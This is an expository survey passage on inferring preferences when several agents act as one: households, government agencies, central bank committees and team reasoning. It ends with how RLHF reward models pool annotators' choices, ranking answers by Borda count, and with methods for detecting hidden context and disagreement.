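Dauphin and colleagues extended the tests to households with three possible decision-makers. They used British data from 1982 to 1993 on 2,745 households, each made up of a married couple and one child aged 16 or over, all three of whom were earning. The children's average age was 21. The data covered 11 categories of goods and 144 months of prices.

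| Household | One decider is enough | Two deciders are enough | Three deciders are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| All families | Rejected | Rejected (p = 0.0002) | Not rejected (p = 0.998) |
| With a daughter | Rejected | Rejected (p = 0.049) | Not rejected (p = 0.999) |
| With a son | Rejected | Not rejected (p = 0.504) | Not needed |
| Child aged 16–21 | Rejected | Rejected (p = 0.008) | Not rejected (p = 0.999) |
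| Child aged 22 or over | Rejected | Not rejected (p = 0.720) | Not needed |

The p-values in the table come from responses to prices. A separate test, based on each member's share of the income, gave the same result in all five rows. For instance, when the child earned more relative to the father, the family spent more on tobacco and less on recreational goods. In three of the rows, the minimum number of deciders equals the size of the household, so the child must be one of the deciders.

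The results for sons and older children don't show that they lack influence, since the test can fail to detect a decision-maker. Dauphin and colleagues suggest that daughters may bargain better because they tend to marry younger and could leave sooner. Selection could also affect the results, since some children may have stayed at home because they had a good deal, while others with bargaining power may have left because they could afford to.

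The three p-values of 0.998 or higher in the last column are less reassuring than they look, because they suggest that the test would rarely have rejected anything at that stage. If the test worked as intended and three deciders were enough, values that high would occur in only about two in a thousand samples, so three of them are surprising even though the samples overlap.

Hotz and colleagues reached a different conclusion in Central Java, where researchers had repeatedly surveyed about 4,500 households. Using data up to 2007 on ten groups of goods, they found that single adults behaved roughly like single consumers. For households with several adults, they rejected both the unitary model and efficiency. Under Browning and Chiappori's test, the asymmetry in two-adult households' price responses was too complex for an efficient couple.

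But two other rank tests disagreed with each other. One rejected efficiency for every type of household, including people living alone, which casts doubt on its result for couples. The other didn't reject it for single adults or for two adults without children. Even the evidence on single adults varied. When Hotz and colleagues compared single adults with all other households together, they didn't reject symmetry for single adults at the usual 5% level, but they did when they divided the other households into three groups.

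The same study found that after droughts, pests and other natural disasters, more people seemed to influence the spending of single adults, possibly relatives who lived elsewhere, while larger households seemed to leave decisions to fewer people. If so, the deciding unit sometimes extends beyond the people who share a home, and it can change with circumstances. This finding is tentative because few households had suffered such a disaster.

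### How hard the collective model is to refute

All these tests assume a particular formula for how spending depends on prices and income, and a wrong formula could itself produce an asymmetry. Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2009), in *Opening the Black Box of Intrahousehold Decision Making*, avoided this problem by testing the choices directly. They used eight rounds of a Russian survey between 1994 and 2003, covering 108 single people and 148 couples, all employed.

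Their unitary test extends the weak axiom of revealed preference to chains of choices. If a household buys basket A when it could afford B, and B when it could afford C, then it shouldn't buy C at prices where A would have cost less. All the single people passed, but 31 couples, or 21%, failed. Since the researchers tested each household separately, differences in taste between households can't explain the failures.

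To test the collective model, the researchers looked for two sets of preferences, one per partner, that would make all of a couple's purchases efficient, and every couple passed. To see how demanding this test was, they divided each household's budget between the partners, let the division change from one period to the next, and required each partner's choices to be consistent. They also calculated how often households that spent at random would fail.

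| Partners' shares of the budget | Couples failing, out of 148 | Random households failing, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% each | 31 | 12.6% |
| 49% and 51%, in either order | 16 | 10.2% |
| 45% and 55%, in either order | 1 | 4.1% |
| 40% and 60%, in either order | 0 | 2.2% |
| Everything to one partner, in either order | 0 | 0.05% |

The first row is equivalent to the unitary model. Allowing the shares to move by one percentage point in either direction accounts for about half of the failures, so small shifts in bargaining power could explain much of the apparent inconsistency.

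A single household's record proves little, as the last column shows. Random spending would usually pass even the unitary test, and real couples failed it more often than random ones did. Cherchye and colleagues put more weight on the sample as a whole. With a 40–60 division, 96% of simulated samples contained at least one failing household, so the absence of failures among the real couples is informative. When one partner could control everything in each period, that figure was only 7.5%. The general collective model includes this case, so it would be at least as hard to refute with these data.

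Naidoo raises the same concern about the wider literature. Many studies have failed to reject efficiency, but researchers have rarely checked whether their tests could detect inefficiency. In Lechene and Preston's theory, the asymmetric part of the Slutsky matrix can have rank 2 for couples who don't cooperate but both contribute to all shared goods, and the rank is generally higher if one partner leaves the other to pay for some of those goods. The rank of 1 found in Canada is therefore some evidence of efficiency, but it isn't decisive, because the rank for uncooperative couples also falls to 1 or less if the partners have identical tastes.

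The theory also means that a rank of 2 could come from three people who cooperate or two who don't. The Javanese couples' results would fit either an outside relative's influence or a failure to cooperate.

Research from Burkina Faso shows how much the choice of test can matter. In *How falsifiable is collective rationality?*, Dauphin, Fortin and Lacroix (2018) found that monogamous households passed the standard test of efficiency but clearly failed a new one designed to correct its faults. Bigamous households also failed the new test. In *Decision-making in Complex Households*, Rangel and Thomas also studied farm households there, measuring bargaining power by the plots of land each person owned. They found that the choices of monogamous couples without adult sons at home were consistent with efficiency.

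### What spending reveals about each member

If a couple is efficient and all goods are private, the household can be described in two steps. The partners first divide their money, and each then spends their own part as they like. The rule for dividing the money is called the sharing rule. Let $\rho(m,z)$ be the husband's amount when the couple spends $m$ in total and the distribution factor is $z$. If an analyst can see how much goes on men's and women's clothing, then

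$$c_H = f_H\big(\rho(m,z)\big), \qquad c_W = f_W\big(m-\rho(m,z)\big)$$

where $f_H$ and $f_W$ show how much each partner spends on clothes out of their own amount.

Suppose an extra £100 of household spending adds £6 to spending on men's clothing and £4 to spending on women's. Suppose also that moving a benefit from husband to wife, with total spending unchanged, lowers spending on men's clothing by £3 and raises spending on women's by £3. The £3 fall is half of what an extra £100 adds to men's clothing, so the husband must have lost half of what he gets from an extra £100. The £3 rise is three-quarters of what an extra £100 adds to women's clothing, so the wife must have gained three-quarters of what she gets from an extra £100. Because total spending is unchanged, his loss equals her gain. If he gets £$h$ of each extra £100, then $0.5h = 0.75(100-h)$, so $h = 60$. Moving the benefit therefore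 shifted £30 from him to her.

This calculation recovers how the sharing rule changes but not the amount each partner starts with. Suppose a husband with £900 a month spends £90 on clothes. The same records would fit a husband who has £1,100, cares less about clothes and spends £90 on them. If the analyst added £200 to his amount at every level of income, took it from hers and adjusted their assumed tastes to match, the model would predict exactly the same purchases. The analyst can therefore say that the reform made the wife £30 better off, but not whether she had more or less than her husband beforehand.

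Further assumptions can fix the starting point. In *Validating the Collective Model of Household Consumption Using Direct Evidence on Sharing*, Bargain, Lacroix and Tiberti (2018) explain that recent methods recover the whole division by using goods that clearly belong to one person and assuming that preferences are similar between spouses or between types of household. They compared such models with direct evidence because, they note, nobody knew how well the models predicted the real division.

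Researchers can also ask couples how much they spend on each partner. In a Danish survey, wives received on average close to half of the spending that could be assigned to one partner or the other, but in half of the households one partner received at least twice as much as the other. This spending made up only 11% of disposable income, so most of the budget remained unassigned.

Shared goods and affection make the problem harder. When a father buys his daughter a coat, he may be pursuing his own wish to see her warm or giving way to her wish for a coat. Cherchye and colleagues acknowledge that even when selfish preferences can explain a couple's purchases, unselfish ones may explain them equally well. The rank test could detect a daughter's influence on the family's decisions, but it wouldn't measure how much of the budget benefits her.

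### Accounts and devices with several users

Online services face a similar problem when several people use one login. Ryen White and colleagues studied search records from almost four million Americans in *From Devices to People* (2014). Their data identified both the machine and the person, and more than half of the machines had searches from several people. A service that treats each machine as one user would therefore often infer a mixture of several people's preferences.

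Amy Zhang and colleagues tried to separate such mixtures using film ratings in *Guess Who Rated This Movie* (2012). Their method describes each film by a short list of numbers and assumes that one person's rating is roughly a weighted sum of those numbers, with the weights representing that person's tastes. If two people share an account, two sets of weights should explain its ratings better than one. The algorithm has to infer the weights and sort the ratings by person at the same time, much as multi-intention IRL does with demonstrations. The method could reliably identify a significant fraction of shared accounts.

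The task is easier if the analyst already knows who lives in the household and has examples of each person's ratings. In *Identifying Users from Their Rating Patterns* (2011), José Bento and colleagues used data of this kind to work out who had given each of 5,450 unlabelled ratings, and were right about 96% of the time. The time at which people rated films helped most, and was much more informative than the ratings themselves.

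A method can therefore achieve this kind of accuracy without learning what each person likes. Two flatmates with the same tastes would be easy to tell apart if one watched films at breakfast and the other at midnight. Without labels, an analyst relying on viewing times could mistake one person with two routines for two users. A film service can check for such mistakes by asking who lives in the household, but an analyst can't do the same for the subagents of a single person. Even when the service knows who lives there, a film that the flatmates chose together has no correct label, because it may be a compromise that neither would have chosen alone.

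## Institutions: inferring what an agency, a committee or a team wants

Institutions often leave better records than households do. A highway agency documents the routes it rejected as well as the one it built, and a central bank announces its interest rate after every policy meeting. Economists have used such records since the 1960s to estimate what institutions want, mostly by treating each institution as a single agent.

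### A highway agency as one chooser

In 1965, according to Econlib, one of Daniel McFadden's graduate students at Berkeley asked him for help analysing where California's highway department had put its freeways. Economists' usual methods suited quantities that vary continuously, such as pounds of sugar, but a freeway has to take one of a few possible routes. McFadden's solution was the conditional logit model, which is the Boltzmann rule with each option's value written as a weighted sum of its features.

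McFadden (1976), in *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy*, applied this approach to the California Division of Highways. He observed which routes the agency selected and assumed that it behaved as if it followed a single decision rule. He then examined whether the rule was a benefit-cost calculation, whether political factors affected it, and how the agency valued indirect benefits and costs.

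The ratio of two fitted weights implies a rate of exchange. Suppose the weights are −0.2 for each million dollars of cost and −0.01 for each home demolished. Since 0.01/0.2 = 0.05, the agency behaves as if it would spend \$50,000 to spare one home. But it may be that nobody who works there holds that view. In a survey from the same year, *Quantal Choice Analysis*, McFadden pointed out that one subject who draws a new utility function before every choice is formally equivalent to a population with fixed but different utility functions. The same route data could therefore come from one agency whose judgement wavers or from several engineers with fixed but different preferences who each decide some of the routes.

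Sometimes a single rule explains very little of an agency's choices. Fridstrøm and Elvik (1997), in *The barely revealed preference behind road investment priorities*, studied how Norway's regional road administration ranked competing projects within each county. Costs and benefits had statistically significant but small effects, and costs mattered more. Officials also preferred smaller projects to larger ones with the same benefit-cost ratio. Most of the variation in rankings remained unexplained. That variation could have reflected local knowledge missing from the data, arbitrary decisions, or differences in preferences between counties, and a model with one set of weights treats all three as noise.

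### What a rail planner gave up for votes

Fajgelbaum, Gaubert and colleagues (2023), in *Political Preferences and Transport Infrastructure*, estimated the preferences behind California's high-speed rail plan, which voters approved in 2008 with 52.6% in favour. They assumed that a single planner placed the stations to maximise a weighted sum of local income gains and total votes. They first estimated that an extra 0.03 to 0.10 percentage points of expected local income gains raised the local vote for the plan by one percentage point.

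They then compared the plan with alternatives that the planner could have chosen, such as moving a station to the next-largest urban area without one. Each rejected alternative limits the possible weights. If $W$ is the percentage gain in income, $V$ is the percentage of votes and $\lambda$ is the weight on votes, the planner maximises

$$W + \lambda V$$

For example, suppose that moving one station would have added 0.1% to income but lost half a percentage point of votes. The planner's refusal implies that $\lambda$ is at least 0.2. If another move would have gained half a point of votes but reduced income by 0.3%, refusing it implies that $\lambda$ is at most 0.6.

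By these estimates, the planner would give up as much as 0.89% in aggregate income gains for one more percentage point of votes, or 0.14% if the analyst uses the higher cost forecasts of 2022. A planner who ignored votes would have put many stations closer to the big cities, whose residents would have supported the project anyway, and the projected gross benefits would have been 15% to 25% higher.

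A strong weight on votes need not mean that the planner valued popularity for its own sake. The project needed a majority and won a narrow one, so someone who cared only about incomes might also have sought votes to save it. The proposition also required stations in several named regions, including Sacramento and the Central Valley. An analyst has to decide whether these requirements were limits on the planner or part of what the planner wanted, which depends on whether "the planner" includes the legislators.

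### A central bank's loss function

Economists usually describe a central bank's preferences by a loss function, which it tries to keep small. A common form is

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\delta^t\Big[(\pi_t-\pi^*)^2+\lambda\,y_t^2+\nu\,(i_t-i_{t-1})^2\Big]$$

Here $\pi_t$ is inflation, $\pi^*$ is the bank's inflation target, $y_t$ is the gap between actual and sustainable output, $i_t$ is the interest rate and $\delta$ is a discount factor. The weight $\lambda$ measures how much the bank cares about output, and $\nu$ measures how much it dislikes changing the rate. To estimate the target and weights, an analyst models how the economy responds to interest rates, assumes that the bank sets the rate optimally, and finds the values that best explain the data. This is inverse reinforcement learning under another name, with the economic model as the transition function.

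Dennis (2006), in *The policy preferences of the US Federal Reserve*, applied the method to the years after Paul Volcker became chairman in 1979. He estimated an inflation target of about 1.4% and a significant weight on smooth interest rates, and found that the resulting policy described the data of the 1980s and 1990s well. The 2001 version of his paper put the target at 2.0%, and at 5.9% for the period before Volcker, under Arthur Burns and William Miller.

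Burns probably did not want nearly 6% inflation. The economist Athanasios Orphanides has argued that policymakers in the 1970s badly overestimated how much the economy could produce, which would lead them to set interest rates too low even if they wanted low inflation. An analyst who assumes they understood the economy will mistake their error for a higher inflation target.

The estimates also depend on the form of the loss function. Ilbas, Røisland and Sveen (2013), in *The Influence of the Taylor rule on US Monetary Policy*, added a reluctance to depart from the Taylor rule, a formula that sets the interest rate from inflation and output, and found strong support for including this reluctance. *Implicit quantile preferences of the Fed and the Taylor rule* (2025) replaces the average loss with preferences over good and bad scenarios. Kocherlakota (2025), in *Asymmetries in federal reserve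 objectives*, used individual policymakers' projections and found that overshooting the long-run targets for inflation and unemployment adds to the loss, while undershooting them reduces it. He also sorted the projections into five types, which is a reason to look at the members separately.

### How a committee can look like a cautious person

In most central banks a committee sets the interest rate, and its voting rule can make the committee look reluctant to change it. Suppose a committee has five members whose preferred rates are always evenly spaced, a quarter of a percentage point apart. The rate moves in quarter-point steps, each step needs four votes, and members vote for any step that brings the rate closer to the one they prefer. None of them minds changing the rate. The third column shows what the committee does when the median member's preferred rate rises and falls, starting from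 3%.

| Meeting | Median member's preferred rate | Committee's decision | Single agent's preferred rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.25 | 3.00 | 3.11 |
| 3 | 3.50 | 3.25 | 3.21 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 3.50 | 3.46 |
| 5 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 6 | 3.25 | 3.50 | 3.39 |
| 7 | 3.00 | 3.25 | 3.29 |

The last column comes from a single agent that shares the median member's view but dislikes changing the rate. At each meeting this agent minimises $(i_t-m_t)^2+\nu(i_t-i_{t-1})^2$, where $m_t$ is the median member's preferred rate. The value of $\nu$ that best fits the committee's decisions is 1.33. If the agent rounds to the nearest quarter point, it makes the same seven decisions as the committee. An analyst who fitted this model would therefore infer that the committee strongly prefers smooth rates, even though no member has that preference.

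A large shock would distinguish the committee from a single agent who prefers smooth changes. If the median member's preferred rate jumped from 3% to 5%, the committee would raise the rate by 1.75 percentage points at once, because four members would vote for every step up to 4.75%. The single agent would raise it by only 0.75 points. A change of membership would also help distinguish them, because the committee's inertia would disappear if new members all agreed with the median member, whereas a single agent would still prefer smooth changes.

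*Monetary Policy by Committee* (Riboni and Ruge-Murcia, 2010) compares four decision rules. In the consensus model, a change needs a supermajority, as in the example. In the agenda-setting model, the chair controls which proposals the committee votes on. In the dictator model, the chair decides alone, and in the simple majority model, the median member's view prevails. Riboni and Ruge-Murcia fitted all four models by maximum likelihood to the decisions of five central banks, in the United States, Canada, Britain, Sweden and the euro area. The consensus model fitted best for every bank, even though their formal procedures differ. In the simple majority and dictator models, the rate follows one person's wishes, so neither model creates inertia by itself.

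Members who think ahead can make the inertia worse. The rate agreed today is the starting point for the next meeting, so a member may resist a change that currently seems right for fear that others will block its reversal later. *The Dynamic (In)efficiency of Monetary Policy by Committee* (Riboni and Ruge-Murcia, 2005) showed in an earlier model that when members disagree and care about the future, they make inefficient decisions that stay close to the previous rate. The paper offers this as an explanation of why central banks change rates so seldom.

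Votes can also mislead an analyst about how much power a committee's chair has. In transcripts from the Federal Reserve's committee, the chair's proposal always wins a majority, with limited dissent. That record would fit either a chair who dictates policy or one who proposes only what the others will accept. *The Power of the Federal Reserve Chair* (Riboni and Ruge-Murcia, 2020) found that the second account fits better, and that no chair can move far from the median view. *Overconfidence, Monetary Policy Committees and Chairman Dominance* (Claussen, Matsen and colleagues, 2011) shows that the chair's control of the agenda and the members' overconfidence could together explain why members often disagree and yet the chair almost never loses.

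### The discursive dilemma

Committees also state reasons, which may not fit their decisions. Suppose three members agree that they should raise the interest rate if and only if inflation will overshoot the target and the economy can bear a rise.

| Member | Will inflation overshoot? | Can the economy bear a rise? | Raise the rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Boris | Yes | No | No |
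| Chen | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every member is consistent, but a majority accepts each reason for a rate rise and a majority rejects the rise, which is known as the discursive dilemma. If the committee published its majority forecasts and left the rate alone, an analyst who treated it as one agent would conclude that it tolerates high inflation, even though no member does.

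Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem goes beyond majority voting. Like Arrow's theorem, their result rules out a combination of reasonable requirements. No procedure can accept every combination of consistent individual judgements, treat all members alike, decide every question by the same rule using only the members' judgements on that question, and always produce complete and consistent group judgements.

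In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit argue that some groups are agents with attitudes of their own. A group that acts over time needs consistent judgements, because others will hold it to its past statements. Some of its judgements therefore have to differ from the majority's. Suppose a three-member committee votes only on two reasons for raising a rate and accepts what follows. It can end up raising the rate even though two members think it shouldn't. To predict the committee's next decision, an observer would need to know what it has accepted. In this case, a poll of members on whether to raise the rate would give the wrong answer.

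An individualist can reply that the members' votes and the voting rule still determine everything the committee does. "The committee believes inflation will overshoot" would then be shorthand for a fact about three people and a voting rule. Kirk Ludwig defends a view of this kind in *From Individual to Plural Agency* (2016), analysing statements about what a group does as statements about what its members do. List and Pettit accept that group attitudes depend entirely on the members. But they argue that one can't find the group's answer to a question by looking only at the members' answers to that question, and that describing the group as an agent is often the only practical way to predict it.

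The individualist can also object that, under the premise-based rule, Boris can prevent the rise by falsely voting that inflation won't overshoot. The committee's official judgements would then be consistent, but they would partly reflect his tactics. An analyst who took them as the group's beliefs would get its preferences wrong as well.

### The representative consumer

Estimates of a central bank's preferences depend on a model of how the public responds, and many such models treat the public as one representative consumer. In *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (1992), the economist Alan Kirman argued that there is no good reason to expect people who each maximise utility to behave collectively like one person who does. Theorists had shown in the 1970s that individual maximisation places almost no restrictions on how total demand responds to prices.

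Kirman pointed out that even when a representative consumer reproduces a population's total spending, it may respond differently from that population once a policy changes. Similarly, the drinker's two models agreed on 32 acceptances but disagreed about a surcharge. Kirman's most striking objection is that the representative consumer can prefer one situation to another even though every person it represents prefers the second. An economist who used it to choose between policies could therefore recommend one that everybody opposes, even if the model fits total spending perfectly.

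### When members reason as a team

So far the analyst has chosen the unit of agency. In the theories of team reasoning developed by Robert Sugden, Michael Bacharach and Natalie Gold, the people involved have to choose it too. A person can ask "What should I do?" or "What should we do?", and the two questions can lead to different actions even with the same information.

The prisoner's dilemma is a standard example. In this version, each cell gives your payoff first and the other player's second.

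| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | −3, 4 |
| You defect | 4, −3 | 1, 1 |

A self-interested player defects, because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. A player who reasons as part of a team looks for the best pair of actions for the team. If the team's goal is to maximize the total payoff, that pair is mutual cooperation, with a total of 6, so each player cooperates.

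Suppose an analyst sees two people cooperate. One explanation is altruism, in which each gives the other's payoff the same weight as their own. Mutual cooperation is then worth 6 to each of them, mutual defection 2, and a mixed outcome 1, so an altruist who expects the other person to cooperate will also cooperate. The pair's actions could therefore reflect either altruistic individual preferences or the pursuit of a shared goal.

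The explanations differ when players expect each other to defect. An altruist who is sure that the other will defect also defects, since that makes the total 2 instead of 1. Two altruists can therefore get stuck at mutual defection, because neither can improve the total by changing alone. They avoid this if both ask what "we" should do.

Bacharach allowed for doubt about whether other players will reason as team members. Suppose one person in four does and everyone else defects. If the team reasoners cooperate, the average total for a pair is 1.875, which is less than the 2 they would get if everybody defected, so they should defect. But if the one in four are altruists who expect one another to cooperate, each does best by cooperating, because this raises the pair's expected total from 1.75 to 2.25. An experimenter who knew what players expected of one another could in principle use such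 cases to distinguish team reasoning from altruism.

The distinction matters for predicting what people will do in other situations. Someone who works late out of altruism towards a colleague might also lend that colleague money, while someone who does it for the team's project might refuse the loan and might stop helping after moving to another team. An analyst who had fitted a fixed weight on the colleague's welfare would not expect the refusal or the end of the help.

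The theorists disagree about how a person comes to think as "we". For Bacharach, it depends on how the person frames the situation. Common interests can prompt the "we" frame, but the person doesn't choose it by calculation. Sugden puts more weight on assurance that the others will reason in the same way. Gold and Sugden (2007) explain collective intentions as those that people form through team reasoning.

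### Inferring who is on a team

People watching strangers can often tell who is working together. According to inverse planning, a psychological theory closely related to IRL, people infer someone's beliefs and desires by working out which ones would have led to that person's actions. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) lists social groups among the extensions of this theory, alongside habits, emotions and moral norms.

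*Theory of Minds* (Shum et al., 2019) presents a model that infers which agents are on the same team. Each hypothesis divides the agents into teams. The model plans for each team as if one agent controlled all its members, and each team responds to what it expects the others to do. An observer can then use Bayes' rule to compare the hypotheses as the agents move.

One of their settings was a hunt on a grid, where catching a stag takes more than one hunter but anyone can catch a hare alone. For illustration, suppose that hunters with a joint plan each head for the stag 90% of the time, and hunters acting alone do so 10% of the time. If the observer starts with even odds and sees two hunters head for the stag, the probability that they are a team is

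$$\frac{0.9^2}{0.9^2+0.1^2}\approx 0.99$$

If only one hunter heads for the stag, the odds stay even. Shum and colleagues found that their model recovered the relationships from a few observations and that its inferences closely matched people's judgements. But this kind of evidence depends on what we assume solitary hunters expect. Two hunters with no joint plan would also both go for the stag if each predicted that the other would.

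In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (2025), Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues study agents that infer from a partner's behaviour whether the partner is disposed to reciprocate, then use that inference to decide whether to cooperate. The agents play many different games, so they can't rely on a single action that always means "cooperate".

Larger groups are harder to compute because the number of possible groupings grows very fast. Three agents can be divided into teams in 5 ways, four in 15 and ten in 115,975. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) combines a language model, which can propose explanations of what an agent believes and wants, with a Bayesian calculation that weighs them against the agent's actions. The same approach could shorten the list of groupings if the language model proposed a few plausible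 ones. Any grouping the model left out would get zero probability, however well that grouping explained the agents' actions.

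## Many respondents treated as one agent: preference data for language models

The reward models that companies use to train chatbots usually treat everyone who supplied data as a single agent, whereas the model that sorts hunters into teams compares many possible groupings.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback fits these models to people's choices between pairs of answers. With only two options, the Boltzmann rule is known as the Bradley–Terry model. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that somebody prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

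$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here the reward function is a neural network. The formula, like the likelihood for a single agent's record, does not identify who made each choice, so it treats all respondents as one agent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that when respondents differ, this statistical assumption is also an assumption about social choice. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, makes the same assumption.

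### Which answer wins

Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Everyone always chooses according to their ranking, and every pair appears equally often. The best-fitting rewards are 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C.

| Comparison | People who prefer the first | Share predicted by the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
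| B or C | 100% | 82% |

A majority prefers A to B, yet the model puts B first. The reason is that at the best fit, every answer $y$ satisfies

$$\sum_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z) = \sum_{z \neq y} \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)$$

The left side is the answer's Borda count, the average number of rivals it beats. That is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for A, 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 for B and 0.4 + 0 = 0.4 for C. An answer with a higher reward has a larger right side, so the rewards must rank the answers by their Borda counts. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) traces this identity to the work of Ernst Zermelo, which came before Bradley and Terry rediscovered it.

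B has a reasonable claim to win, since nobody ranks it last and 40% rank A last. But the engineers can reverse the result through small decisions about the data, perhaps without realising that they are choosing a voting rule. A comes first if C is never among the candidates, or if people compare A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs. A also comes first if the analyst takes a majority vote on each pair before fitting the model, which *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) describes as a common way to combine annotators' judgements.

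### Hidden context

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a person's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the person's identity, the instructions they received, the day of the week or a passing error of judgement. They prove that fitting a Bradley–Terry model ranks options by Borda count whatever the hidden context is. The theorem therefore applies both to a crowd with fixed tastes and to one person whose moods change.

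In their main example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from well-off families. The users say whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. Suppose the information is worth +5 to the 20% who need it and −1 to everyone else. Its average value is +0.2, but at a precision of 1, users choose an answer that includes it over one that doesn't in only 41% of comparisons. A reward model fitted to these comparisons would teach the chatbot to leave the information out.

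Pooling doesn't always go wrong like this. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the fitted rewards rank options by their average utility if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option. In general, though, no method that uses only comparisons can guarantee to rank options correctly by average utility, even with unlimited data.

Respondents can also benefit from misreporting their preferences under Borda counts. In the example with three answers, if just over a third of the majority claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall below 1.2 and A would win.

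Their remedy is to estimate a distribution of utilities for each answer instead of a single number. One version fits a mean and a variance, and the other fits probabilities for a set of evenly spaced utility values. A wide distribution suggests that something outside the model affects people's choices.

They tested this on comparisons collected by the AI company Anthropic. People were asked to choose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers removed the labels showing which instruction applied, then measured how often each reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on prompts designed to trick chatbots into misbehaving.

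| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with people about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution over set values, both, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution over set values, both, using a pessimistic estimate | 13.4% | 66.2% |

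The improvement came from judging each answer pessimistically, by the bottom 1% of its distribution, which penalises answers that are excellent by one standard and terrible by another. Judging by the average made things worse. These figures describe the preferences of reward models, and the researchers didn't train chatbots on them.

The method also detected the mixture. In the mean-and-variance version, the answers explained 89% of the variation in utility for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. The corresponding figures in the other version were 63%, 53% and 41%. Because 53% indicates a mixture in one version and a single objective in the other, an analyst can interpret such a figure only by comparing it with others from the same version. A low figure also doesn't show whether the conflict is between people or within one person. Here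 the spread came from two sets of instructions, and a single person following both could have produced it.

### Disagreement or wavering

Suppose 100 people are each offered a drink on one evening, and 32 accept. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that such anonymous, one-off choices can't show whether some people always accept or everyone sometimes does, but that asking the same people again can.

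Score each choice as +1 or −1, and let $\tau$ be the variance between people in their average score. If $D_{\text{diff}}$ is the chance that two different people choose differently, and $D_{\text{same}}$ is the chance that one person does so when asked twice, then

$$D_{\text{diff}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

If 32 of 100 people accept, two different people give different answers 2 × 0.32 × 0.68, or 44%, of the time. If everyone has the same 32% chance of accepting, one person asked twice also gives different answers 44% of the time, and $\tau$ is zero. If 32 people always drink and the rest never do, nobody changes their answer, and $\tau$ is 0.87.

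Some people may have no preference and pick at random because the form requires an answer. An option to abstain can distinguish them from people who waver between real preferences, which repeated questions can't do. Saravanan and colleagues tested their theory only on synthetic data. The theory assumes that a person's two answers are independent given their lasting tastes, so someone who remembers the first answer and repeats it will look more decided than they are. Two people may also give consistently different answers because they read "helpful" differently, even if they have the same values.

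Comparisons between pairs of answers can also hide groups of respondents. If half of the respondents rank three answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, they split evenly on every pair. They also split evenly if all six possible rankings are equally common. Complete rankings would distinguish the two populations, because nobody in the first one ranks B at the top. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports the general result that identifying hidden types of annotator requires rankings of at least three answers.

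Asking people the same question repeatedly can also reveal how strongly they feel. If each student compared the two answers about college ten times, low-income students would choose the Pell Grant information almost every time, and the others about three times. An analyst could then estimate each student's utility and average the results, instead of averaging the votes.

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, calculate how many times each person must repeat a comparison before chatbots can be ranked by average utility. With a simple estimator, halving the gap in average utility between two chatbots can quadruple the number of repeats needed per person. Their better estimators need only a fixed number of extra repeats each time the gap halves, and they prove that no method can improve on this rate. Existing data fall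 well short of what is needed. A January 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

### People asked twice

Ordinary surveys provide the clearest measurement of both kinds of variation. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) analyses a dataset in which the same people answered the same questions twice. After removing the differences between questions, 54.8% of the variation in a single answer came from people's lasting views on particular questions, and another 6.4% from a lasting tendency to give high or low answers. Almost all of the rest, 37.5%, was transient. If comparisons of chatbot answers are similar, treating all disagreement as noise discards most of what a model could learn about individuals, while treating it all as taste causes the model to fit a lot of noise.

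There is less evidence about chatbots. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of answers to their own past questions, then judged the same pairs again after three days. They made the same choice in 51 of 75 cases (68%), repeating 74% of their strong preferences and 59% of their slight ones. Because the participants judged answers to their own questions, the study has no measure of disagreement between people to compare with these figures.

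*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) measured both agreement between annotators and the consistency of individual annotators, but for ratings of how similar two answers were. On a five-point scale, different annotators' ratings were within one point of each other 78% to 84% of the time, and individual annotators were highly consistent when they rated a pair again. Similarity is probably easier to judge consistently than preference.

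Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some answers express no preference. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings, one person scored the same exchange 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In that exchange, a user says hello and the chatbot offers to help. In a second dataset, people rated how harmful various requests were. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, 29% of people's ratings differed by more than 15 points.

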